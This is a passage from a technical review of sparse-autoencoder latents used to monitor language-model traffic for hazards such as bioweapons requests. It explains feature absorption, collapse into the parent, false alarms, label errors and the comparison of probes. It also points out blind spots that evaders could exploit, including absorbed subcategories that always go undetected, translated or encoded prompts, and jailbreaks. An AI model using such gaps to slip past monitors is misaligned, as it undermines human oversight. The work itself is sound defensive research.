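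The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Chanin and colleagues compared them with the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. No SAE matched the probes. Sparse SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones tended to have letter latents with low precision and high recall. On average, the best scores came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed between letters. For z, a rare letter, the lowest L0 available was best.

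One SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent numbered 6510 that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and the linear probe correctly detects an S from the same activations, so the activations do contain the first-letter information.

Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

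Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. The effect was above 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent. Removing the word "short" might wreck the answer for reasons unrelated to its first letter, so they removed only the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. Setting the latent to zero now had almost no effect, which showed that latent 1085 had mattered for spelling because of its component along the "starts with S" direction.

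Ordinary feature splitting is easier to handle than absorption. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one latent fires on words starting with a small l and another on words starting with a capital L. Anyone looking for an L detector will find both, and using them together works much better than using either alone. With absorption, the label and top passages of latent 6510 don't show that "short" is an exception, and the label of latent 1085 doesn't show that the latent carries information about the letter S.

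### Counting absorbed cases

A single word could be a curiosity, so Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate and measured it across hundreds of SAEs. For each letter, they proceeded as follows:

1. They started from the best latent for the letter and added further ones as long as each raised F1 by more than 0.03. This kept ordinary splits, such as small and capital L, from counting as failures.
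2. They collected the words on which all of these latents were silent but the linear probe was right. If there were more than 200, they took a random 200.
3. They used a fast approximation to ablation to estimate how much each active latent contributed to the model's answer.
4. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0.

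The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of true cases the probe identified. For example, suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words starting with S, latent 6510 does not activate on 150 of them (all of which the researchers check), and 60 of these pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is 6%, although the latent missed 15% of the words.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement, placing each one roughly in the middle of a range that gave similar results (0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the next latent). The "short" case clears the last two thresholds by a wide margin.

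The rate is probably an undercount. It leaves out words for which two or more latents share the parent's direction, and it misses partial absorption because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest a looser measure that skips ablation and counts how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. They used the strict one to be sure that absorption exists. The looser measure would be more useful for someone building a monitor, since missed cases matter regardless of how many latents caused them.

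Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The effect of sparsity follows from the derivation. Width probably matters because a parent can lose cases only to a child that has its own latent, and larger dictionaries have latents for more children. A biology latent might lose cases in this way to a well-known weapons programme, but not to a laboratory step too rare to have a latent.

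Chanin and colleagues found absorption at every SAE size and sparsity they tested. It also appeared in SAEs they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including ones that fix the number of active latents. Absorption rates varied a lot between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

These rates are not a reliable guide to absorption in hazardous subjects. Starting with S is a clear-cut property that "short" always has. Membership of "biological weapons" is much fuzzier and its children overlap, which could weaken absorption, as in the third row of the toy table. But exceptions in a bioweapons latent would be much harder to notice without a large set of labelled conversations, whereas those in a spelling latent are easy to find with an English dictionary.

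### When the parent replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the opposite loss, where the parent's direction survives and the children disappear. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for fruit instead of separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. "Collapse into the parent" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "absorption" for cases where the parent latent stops firing.

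Their model gives child $i$ the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. Here $v$ is the parent's direction and $r_i$ is whatever sets this child apart from its siblings. All of these have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and $\alpha$ controls how distinctive the children are. An input that contains $k$ of the children is their sum:

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i$$

The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent, however strongly it fires. With a latent for each child, the SAE rebuilds $x$ exactly and pays $\lambda k$. With only a parent latent, it gets $k\,v$ right but loses everything that distinguishes the children, so it pays an error of $\alpha^2 k$ plus $\lambda$ for the one latent. The parent is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k$, which for two or more children means

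$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

If $\alpha^2$ is 0.5 and three children are present, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $0.5 \times 3 / 2 = 0.75$. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, separate children give a loss of 1.8 and the parent gives 2.1, so keeping the children separate is better. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the losses are 2.7 and 2.4, so collapsing the children into the parent is better.

If only one child is present, collapse never lowers the loss, because the loss is $\lambda$ with the child and $\lambda + \alpha^2$ with the parent. This pressure to drop the latent for a laboratory step therefore comes from texts that mix several similar steps, not from texts about one step. However, the formula doesn't account for dictionary size, and an SAE with too few latents may leave out rare children anyway.

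Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data for 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. They calculated the loss of both strategies on each sample and recorded the $\lambda$ at which the parent's loss became lower on half of the samples with two or more children. The formula predicted this $\lambda$ with a median error of 2.6% and a maximum error of 5.3%. This is limited evidence for the formula, because the test adds up the same losses that the derivation compares. A better test is whether trained SAEs switch at the predicted point. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs with a fixed number of active latents on 16 combinations, and 12 came within one latent of the prediction. The other four all had families of 16 children and kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguished the children.

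The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, on public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model. They had publicly committed in advance to a simple measure, the share of a family's words that had the same most active latent. If the theory carried over, families with lower thresholds should have higher shares, and they set a correlation of −0.6 or below as a pass. The correlation was +0.41, in the wrong direction, and the test failed again on the larger Pythia-410m.

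They attributed much of the failure to family size, since one latent can win by chance more easily in a small family. They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent with how well they match the children on average. With family size held constant, its correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the method before trying it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. None of 500 random draws of unrelated word groups produced correlations that strong.

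The replication on new families makes a fluke unlikely. But the measure came after the failure, it differs between the two layers, and the signal was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. With family size held constant, the predicted threshold depends only on $\alpha^2$, so the correlations mainly support the modest claim that dictionaries lean towards the parent when the children are alike. They don't test the threshold's value, because these SAEs have no $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their checks could not fully distinguish a bad measure from a theory that fails to transfer.

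The two losses leave a monitor with different problems:

| | Feature absorption | Collapse into the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | Parent and child | Parent only |
| On a case of the child | Child fires, parent is silent | Parent fires |
| Main cause | The child rarely or never appears without the parent | Several similar children appear together |
| What the monitor loses | Some cases of the broad concept | The ability to pick out the narrow one |

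Stronger pressure towards sparsity encourages both. But a design that reduces one may not reduce the other, so a claim that an SAE "reduces absorption" needs checking. Zhang and colleagues note that when this claim is made about Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, it refers to general features that fail to fire when they should.

### Training that reaches neither outcome

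Much of the theory above describes dictionaries with the lowest possible loss, which training might not find. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests what training does find, using an experiment from a public list of open mathematical problems in AI safety. The artificial data had 256 features, arranged in 128 pairs, in 64 dimensions. In some pairs the second feature could appear only with the first, and the share of such pairs ranged from none to all. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with 256 or 512 latents, varying the strength of the standard penalty on activity.

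Recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between them. A latent counted as a merge only if it was almost exactly a mixture of two features and clearly different from either one. The absorbing latent in the four-feature model would have counted as a merge.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge, even when every pair was nested. They ended up in what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latent closest to a typical feature had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the number of latents in one setting raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, the best average for any setting.

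Training for twice as long in one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then used a faster and more common training method to train another 3,300 SAEs across the full grid of 165 settings. These also produced no full recoveries and no merges, although a third of them had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features.

This seems to directly contradict the four-feature model, but differences between the set-ups could explain it. Chanin and colleagues used four features in 50 dimensions, usually with none or one present, whereas Plascencia used four times as many features as dimensions, with up to eight present on an average input. Having more features than dimensions doesn't by itself rule out absorption, since the LessWrong post also found it with ten features in nine dimensions, but that is far less crowded than Plascencia's set-up.

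The nested children were also about fifty times rarer than in the four-feature model, appearing on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 20. Merging lowers an SAE's penalty only on inputs where the child appears, so the benefit of merging was much smaller. Because nesting a pair also made the child rarer, the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity. The strict definitions also affect the counts, because a latent that blends several features counts as neither a recovery nor a merge.

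Plascencia does not identify the cause, which could be the limited encoder, the number of features, the finite data or the path training takes. All the SAEs shared one random set of feature directions, so the results might differ with another set.

Real SAEs do not look this diffuse, at least for simple concepts. A latent with an F1 of 0.81 for words starting with S tracks something close to a real feature. Dorrell also tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small against the rule that no latent fires only while another is active, and found no violations among 3,700 latents, which make about 14 million ordered pairs. A dictionary near its optimum should pass this test, but a diffuse one might too if its latents fire often and in many combinations, so the result is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

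The rule held only on text like the SAE's training data. When Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on code, violations appeared, and these tended to be between parent and child latents. For instance, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. So which latents fire together, and which stay silent, can change with the kind of text. A developer who checks a biology latent for exceptions on ordinary web pages would need to check it again on laboratory protocols, code and text in other languages.

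## What splitting and absorption do to misses and false alarms

Splitting and absorption affect both a monitor's misses and its false alarms, and the effects are easier to work out if a concept is treated as the set of inputs that belong to it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* takes this approach. "Biological weapons" is then a set $C$ of messages, and a latent is also a set, $N$, made up of the messages on which it fires. The misses are the messages in $C$ but not in $N$, and the false alarms are the messages in $N$ but not in $C$. The paper adds the two into a single error:

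$$\text{error} = \mu(C \setminus N) + \mu(N \setminus C)$$

where $\mu$ is a share of all inputs. This total is a bad guide for rare hazards because it counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally serious. If one message in 1,000 is hazardous, a latent that never fires has an error of only 0.1%, which is better than most working monitors could manage. So a developer has to look at the two terms separately.

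In these terms, feature splitting means a broad latent's set is roughly the union of several smaller sets $N_1, \dots, N_r$ that hardly overlap. Absorption of a child concept $C_1$ means the parent's latent $N$ misses a non-negligible share of the child's cases ($\mu(C_1 \setminus N) > 0$). This is looser than Chanin and colleagues' definition because it doesn't require another latent to carry the parent's direction.

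The paper also grades how well latents can capture a concept:

- **Detection** requires the latents to fire on every case. It allows any number of false alarms, so a latent that fires on every message detects every hazard.
- **Separation** requires them to fire on every case and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation** applies the same test to the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the data has no examples, and allows a chosen amount of error.

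A monitor needs near separation on ordinary traffic. Approximation also matters, because people trying to evade the monitor may write messages unlike any in the developer's test set.

### When latents can separate a child from its parent

Each message's activations can be pictured as a point in space. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if all the concept's cases lie on one side of such a boundary and everything else lies on the other. If a monitor requires several latents to fire together, each adds a boundary, and the region where all of them fire is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

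This limits how finely such a monitor can divide a subject. The convex hull of a concept is the smallest convex region that contains all its cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that some finite set of latents, all required to fire, can separate a child from the rest of its parent if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C_{\text{child}}) \cap \overline{C_{\text{parent}} \setminus C_{\text{child}}} = \varnothing$$

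In plain words, none of the parent's other cases may lie inside the child's convex hull. (The bar also rules out cases that come arbitrarily close to it.)

Suppose messages about a pathogen lie along a line, with practical requests at 0 and 2 and a history question at 1. If a single latent fires on a convex region that includes both requests, it also fires on the history question, however large the dictionary is. But a monitor that fires when either of two latents fires can catch both requests without flagging the history question, if one latent fires on everything below 0.5 and the other on everything above 1.5. So splitting a narrow concept further can sometimes separate messages that no single latent for the concept could.

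The theorem describes which latents could exist, but training may not find them. Its condition is also easy to meet on a small test set, because one message among a few hundred will rarely fall inside the convex hull of the others in a space of thousands of dimensions. Perfect separation on such a set therefore means little.

Requiring several latents to fire together helped a lot on artificial data. For a concept surrounded by others in two dimensions, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven. The gain was much smaller on one-star sentences from Yelp reviews, where the best combination of three latents raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590. In sparse SAEs, requiring more latents usually lowered the score, because each covered a different part of the concept and few inputs activated them all. If a hazard has split into several latents, a monitor should therefore fire when any one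 of them does.

### The recall of a broad latent

Suppose that a hazard consists of several kinds that do not overlap. Kind $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the hazardous messages, and child latents absorb a fraction $a_i$ of it. If the broad latent is otherwise perfect, it fires on the remaining $1 - a_i$ of each kind. Its recall is the average over kinds, weighted by their shares, and since the shares add up to 1,

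$$\text{recall} = \sum_i s_i (1 - a_i) = 1 - \sum_i s_i a_i$$

Under partial absorption, $a_i$ is the fraction of kind $i$ on which the latent's activity is too weak to reach the alarm threshold.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are hazardous, in five kinds of 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50 messages. Child latents fully absorb the last two kinds, so the broad latent misses them and its recall is $1 - (0.10 + 0.05) = 85\%$. It also fires on 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, so it raises 9,990 false alarms and its precision is only about 8%.

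The dictionary also has a narrow latent for each kind, which catches 90% of that kind and fires on 0.01% of harmless messages. Assuming that the latents' false alarms don't overlap, the options compare as follows:

| Latents in the monitor | Hazardous messages caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent | 850 | 9,990 | 85% | 8% |
| Narrow latents for the last two kinds | 135 | 200 | 13.5% | 40% |
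| Broad latent and those two | 985 | 10,190 | 98.5% | 9% |
| Narrow latents for all five kinds | 900 | 500 | 90% | 64% |

The broad latent has far higher recall than the two narrow ones but far lower precision. It misses every example of the last two kinds, which you can't tell from its recall or precision. Adding the two narrow latents catches nearly all of those examples and raises the number of false alarms by only 2%.

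A recall of 85% would be much less worrying if the misses were random. Someone who sent three hazardous messages would then get all of them past the monitor only about 0.3% of the time ($0.15^3$). With absorption, someone asking about the fifth kind gets past the broad latent every time. A developer will see this only by measuring recall separately for each kind. If the test set contained only the first three kinds, the broad latent would appear to have perfect recall.

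#### If the absorbed kinds are the gravest

The ranking can reverse when some kinds do more harm than others. Let $w_i$ be the harm from one message of kind $i$. The share of total harm that a monitor catches is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i s_i w_i}$$

where $r_i$ is its recall on that kind. Suppose a message of either of the last two kinds is 20 times as harmful as any other. The total harm is then $850 + 150 \times 20 = 3{,}850$ units. The broad latent catches 850 of these, or 22%, while the two narrow latents catch 2,700, or 70%, with about a fiftieth of the false alarms. The broad latent and the two narrow ones together catch 92%.

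The two narrow latents prevent more harm than the broad one when $135w > 850$, which means the absorbed kinds must be more than about 6.3 times as harmful. Nobody can measure such weights precisely, but a developer may only need to judge whether the ratio is closer to 2 or to 100.

#### If nobody listed a kind

With the table's numbers, the best monitor for most purposes is the list of five narrow latents, which has slightly higher recall than the broad latent and eight times the precision. But this depends on the list being complete. If people started sending 200 messages of a sixth kind, which has no latent of its own, the list would still catch 900 hazardous messages, but out of 1,200, so its recall would fall to 75%. The broad latent would catch the new messages if they resemble the other hazardous messages, and its recall would rise to 87.5%. The developer's tests would still show 90%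 recall for the list, because nobody had labelled any examples of the sixth kind.

A broad latent is a reasonable safeguard here because a new or very rare kind probably has no latent of its own to absorb its cases. The broad latent can still miss cases for other reasons. But it complements a list of narrow latents well, because it catches some kinds that nobody thought to list, and the list covers known kinds that it misses. Adding it produces about 10,000 extra alarms, which may be acceptable if a second, more careful check reviews them.

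### Misses and false alarms in real dictionaries

The invented example assumes that the broad latent's false-alarm rate and the amount of absorption are separate facts. In real SAEs they are linked through sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports measurements on 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the same first-letter task as Chanin and colleagues. These are the results for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and a fixed number active per token:

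| L0 | Cases where a child latent fires and no parent latent does | Chance that the parent fires when a child fires | Precision of the main parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 80% |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 42% |
| 640 | about 0% | 99% | 16% |

Making the code less sparse almost eliminated absorption, but it replaced the misses with false alarms. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a typical letter fired on at least half of the words for each of about nine letters. No setting kept both misses and false alarms low, so a developer who chooses an SAE for its low absorption should also check its false-alarm rate.

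Splitting was also messier than the definition suggests. The researchers took the tokens on which a small dictionary's letter latent fired. They then searched the 65,000-latent dictionary with an L0 of 40 for pieces of that latent, meaning latents with at least half of their activity on those tokens. A typical letter had 579 pieces, which together covered only 75% of the tokens. A monitor that replaced the broad latent with all its pieces would therefore need hundreds of latents and still miss a quarter of the tokens.

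The absorbed cases were also scattered across many latents. Most of the absorbing latents stood for single words or word stems, and each accounted for about 1% of the parent's misses. The invented example, with only two child latents, is therefore optimistic. Absorbed cases of a hazard may be less scattered than those of a letter, which covers thousands of unrelated words, but there is no comparable measurement for hazards.

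Absorption also did not explain every miss. Across the SAEs, the absorption rate correlated strongly with the share of cases that the parent missed and another latent detected (0.95), but barely with the total share of misses (0.15). Many of the unexplained misses were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber", whose first letter the model represents only weakly. Adding a narrow latent cannot fix these misses, and a hazard monitor could have similar gaps in languages that the model handles less well.

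A monitor can't always recover the absorbed cases by reading the parent's score before ReLU sets it to zero. In the worked example from the introduction, the biology latent's pre-ReLU score is −1 on the biological-weapons text and 0 on a text about neither biology nor weapons, so any threshold low enough to flag the first also flags the second.

Monitoring looks more promising with SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, because a parent can have a positive score and still be left out when other latents score higher. With 20 active latents, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. A monitor could use those scores, although nobody has yet shown that they distinguish hazardous messages from harmless ones.

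### How reliably latents fire on their own subject

Spelling is an artificial task. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) tested how often latents for ordinary subjects fire when they should. They used latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept, then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the highest-rated snippets.

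The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire, even on snippets rated 9 or 10. For example, the brain-sciences latent did not fire on a passage about proteins that block the regrowth of nerve fibres. Other latents, including one that fired near the word "brain", caught some of the missed cases. Turner and colleagues concluded that several latents jointly represent a broad topic, but they couldn't account for all the clear cases even with groups of latents.

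Tian and colleagues got much higher numbers from the imitation test described in the introduction. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 passages to imitate for each latent. Ten were the passages that activated the latent most strongly, and the other five were sampled from its activating passages in a way that favoured strong activity. They left out labels because these were sometimes too general and led to passages that were less likely to activate the latent. Average sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a latent fired, was between 0.85 and 0.94 across the large Gemma Scope dictionaries.

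The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Turner and colleagues started from a human description and measured how much of it the latent covered, while Tian and colleagues started from passages that already activated the latent and checked whether it also fired on close imitations. If a latent for biological weapons never fires on a certain kind of request, the imitation test has no examples of that kind to imitate, so the latent could score 100% and still miss every such request. A monitor's designer starts from a description of the hazard, so the test by Turner and colleagues is closer to what a monitor needs, though it covered only three concepts.

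The imitation test is more useful for comparing dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160m. The largest dictionaries had more latents that were too rare or too dependent on long context to test, so the test covered a different selection of latents at each size. But the trend remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the latents fired. A developer who moves to a larger dictionary for narrower concepts should therefore expect somewhat less reliable latents.

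Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, question whether dictionary size is the cause of low sensitivity. They measured sensitivity by testing whether latents still fired when a text was paraphrased. In GPT-2 SAEs that each had a fixed number of active latents, they varied that number and the dictionary size separately. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer latents by 14.8 percentage points, while the averages for different dictionary sizes stayed within 1.9 points of each other.

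They traced the loss to latents that were only just above the cut-off for the active set. A small change in wording could push these below it, and the latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. An alarm threshold well above the cut-off would therefore be more stable, but it would miss weak signals.

This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents, but the designs differ. Most of the SAEs in their largest comparison had a separate firing threshold for each latent, so a latent could fire regardless of how strongly others did. Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries were also small, with at most 12,288 latents, and their "rare" latents fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, far more often than a bioweapons latent should fire. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, with the number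 of active latents held at 64, quadrupling the dictionary lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647. Dictionary size probably has some effect of its own, but a developer should compare dictionaries at several sparsity levels before attributing lower sensitivity to size.

Extra detail in a message can also stop latents from firing. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five compatible adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which latents still fired on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the plain noun stopped firing, and the share grew as they added adjectives. Absorption by more specific latents may be part of the reason, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern.

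This doesn't mean a monitor would miss 20% to 60% of detailed requests. Bolik and colleagues counted every latent active on the noun, including many that nobody would choose to detect it, and a monitor can also use the other tokens in the message. But a developer who tests a latent on short, general questions about a hazard should also test it on long, specific ones, which may be more dangerous.

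### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

All of this assumes that the developer knows what a latent is supposed to detect, which they usually learn from its label. Critics point out that the passages that activate a latent most strongly, which are used to write the label, can be unrepresentative. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing the 40 passages shown to the model writing the labels. Using only the strongest examples often gave short, specific labels that fitted those examples but not the latent's weaker activity. Sampling evenly across all strengths could give labels too broad to be meaningful.

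Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned that their labels fitted weak activations less well, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and rounding weak ones down to zero barely affected the reconstruction. This reasoning is fair for explaining the model but less reassuring for monitoring it, because a developer who wants high recall will set a low threshold, and the alarm will then depend on the weak activations that the label describes worst.

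A monitor will produce unexpected false alarms if its label is narrower than the latent, and unexpected misses if the label is broader. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a neuron that fires on dogs and cats to show why common checks catch only one of these mistakes. One check tests whether the inputs that activate the neuron fit the label, and both "pets" and "animals" get a perfect score. Another tests whether the neuron fires on everything the label describes, and "dogs", "cats" and "pets" all get a perfect score. Only "pets" does so on both, so both checks are needed to identify it. The grading by Templeton and colleagues was a check of the first kind, which can't rule out labels that are too broad.

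Researchers who use both checks may still miss an exception if they examine one latent at a time. In a test of *DECODE* (2026), a tool for finding faults in automatic labels, a participant found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The word "state" had its own latent. Each label was accurate on its own, and the participant noticed the arbitrary boundary only by reading the examples for both latents side by side.

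The mix of test examples also affects how accurate a label appears. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma, a language model wrote a rule describing the latent for the letter b. The rule scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, because the sample contained too few of the tokens that the rule wrongly accepted. Harmless messages vastly outnumber hazardous ones in real traffic, so a balanced test set would make a bioweapons label look much more precise than it is. The developer needs enough labelled examples of each hazardous kind to measure recall, and a large sample of ordinary messages to measure false alarms.

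## Detectors trained on labelled examples

A developer who has collected labelled messages to test a latent can also use them to train the detector. Training finds the weights that best separate messages labelled harmful from those labelled harmless, so the developer doesn't need to look for one latent that matches the hazard.

### Weighting latents or activations

The weights can go on the latents of an SAE. With max-pooling, the classifier takes each latent's highest activity anywhere in the message, and the score is

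$$\sigma\Big(b + \sum_i v_i \max_t f_i(x_t)\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the activations at token $t$, and $v_i$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset. This is an SAE probe. The alternative is the linear probe from the introduction, called a direct probe below to keep the two apart.

Both can get around absorption. Suppose, as before, that a parent concept has direction $p$, its child has direction $c$, and the parent latent is silent on the input $p + c$. An SAE probe can give the child latent a positive weight of its own, as long as the labelled examples include cases of the child. For a direct probe the problem doesn't arise. With weights $w = p$, it scores 1 on the parent alone, and on the parent with the child it scores

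$$p \cdot (p + c) = 1$$

Researchers usually compare these detectors by ROC AUC, the chance that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so a developer can't use it to work out how many harmful examples a monitor would catch at a false-alarm rate of, say, 0.1%.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

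In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried both methods on prompts related to biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets, plus one set that they labelled "human". One synthetic set was a copy of another, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64. The activations came from the middle layer of an 18-layer model. A second experiment used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of 1 million latents. The main classifiers were logistic regressions. The SAE probes had a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, while the direct probes had one that only keeps the weights small.

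Pooling made a large difference. With max-pooling, the SAE probes beat the direct probes on every synthetic set, though only slightly on the 18-layer model. On the "human" set, which is probably the closest to real traffic, both methods did better using only the last token, and on Claude 3 Sonnet the direct probe slightly beat the SAE probe. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that max-pooling might make it easier to fit quirks of the synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

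The dictionary's training data also affected the results. The researchers added extra synthetic biology text so that the SAE would learn more detailed biology latents, which improved results on every set except the "human" one. Results also improved when the classifier's text marked speakers the same way the model's training text did. A developer who applies a general-purpose dictionary to chat messages could therefore get a worse detector than the method can produce.

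The SAE probe outperformed the direct probe most clearly on the translated and encoded prompts. With a dictionary trained on a mix containing 90% biology text, the SAE probe had an ROC AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the direct probe, so it ranked about 4% of harmful–harmless pairs the wrong way round instead of 10%. The gap was smaller on the untranslated version of the same prompts. In one example, a student asked about long-term complications after pneumonia. The direct probe classified the question differently when it was in text-message spelling, while the SAE probe classified both versions as harmless.

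The researchers also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. Where the latents did worse than the raw activations, adding the residual closed the gap. More surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the latents. The researchers did not investigate why, but suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a trace of each one in the residual. Whatever the cause, a good score from an SAE probe doesn't show that the dictionary has captured everything relevant to the hazard.

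### A broad judgement from three narrow latents

Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt by a series of yes-or-no checks. These did worse than logistic regression, but they are easy to read. A simplified tree with two levels of checks uses three latents from the dictionary, which respond to:

- mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens
- how to aerosolise something
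- how to keep a pathogen viable

The tree checks one latent and then, depending on the result, one of the other two. The thresholds are all close to zero, so each check effectively tests whether the latent fired.

A combination of these latents can stand in for the broad category that the labels describe, even though no single one represents biological weapons. A latent for dangerous pathogens would presumably fire on a lot of ordinary medicine, and one for aerosols on questions about inhalers or spray paint. So a developer who wants a broad alarm doesn't have to find a broad latent, and which single latent to watch matters much less. A decision tree also suits absorption quite well, because when a general latent doesn't fire, the tree can check the specific latent that absorbed some of its cases.

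This tree is more an illustration than a working monitor, because a request about another part of the subject might activate none of the three latents and go undetected. Bricken and colleagues suggested such trees for situations where being easy to understand matters more than performance.

### A false sign of harmlessness

People can check what an SAE probe has learned by reading the labels of its latents. When Bricken and colleagues did so, they often found a latent with a large negative weight, meaning that the classifier treated it as a sign of harmlessness. It fired on instructions for formatting academic publications, such as word counts and italics, which have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous.

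The fault was in the labelled data. The latent fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and a strong majority of its activity there was on prompts labelled harmless, so formatting did predict the label in those sets. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, scores fell on most of the synthetic sets but hardly changed on the "human" set, as expected if the pattern existed only in the synthetic data.

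A direct probe trained on the same labels can learn the same false pattern, and its weights are much harder to read. This gives SAE probes a real advantage, but there are other ways to find such mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues studied a data set for telling human writing from ChatGPT's in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). An SAE latent that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran a direct probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were also on punctuation.

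### When direct probes did better

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, and the results made the team less interested in SAEs in general. They had trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

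The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also made some alarming requests innocuous, for example by adding instructions to only count the words in the text. The 3,850 examples in the main test came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were absent from training.

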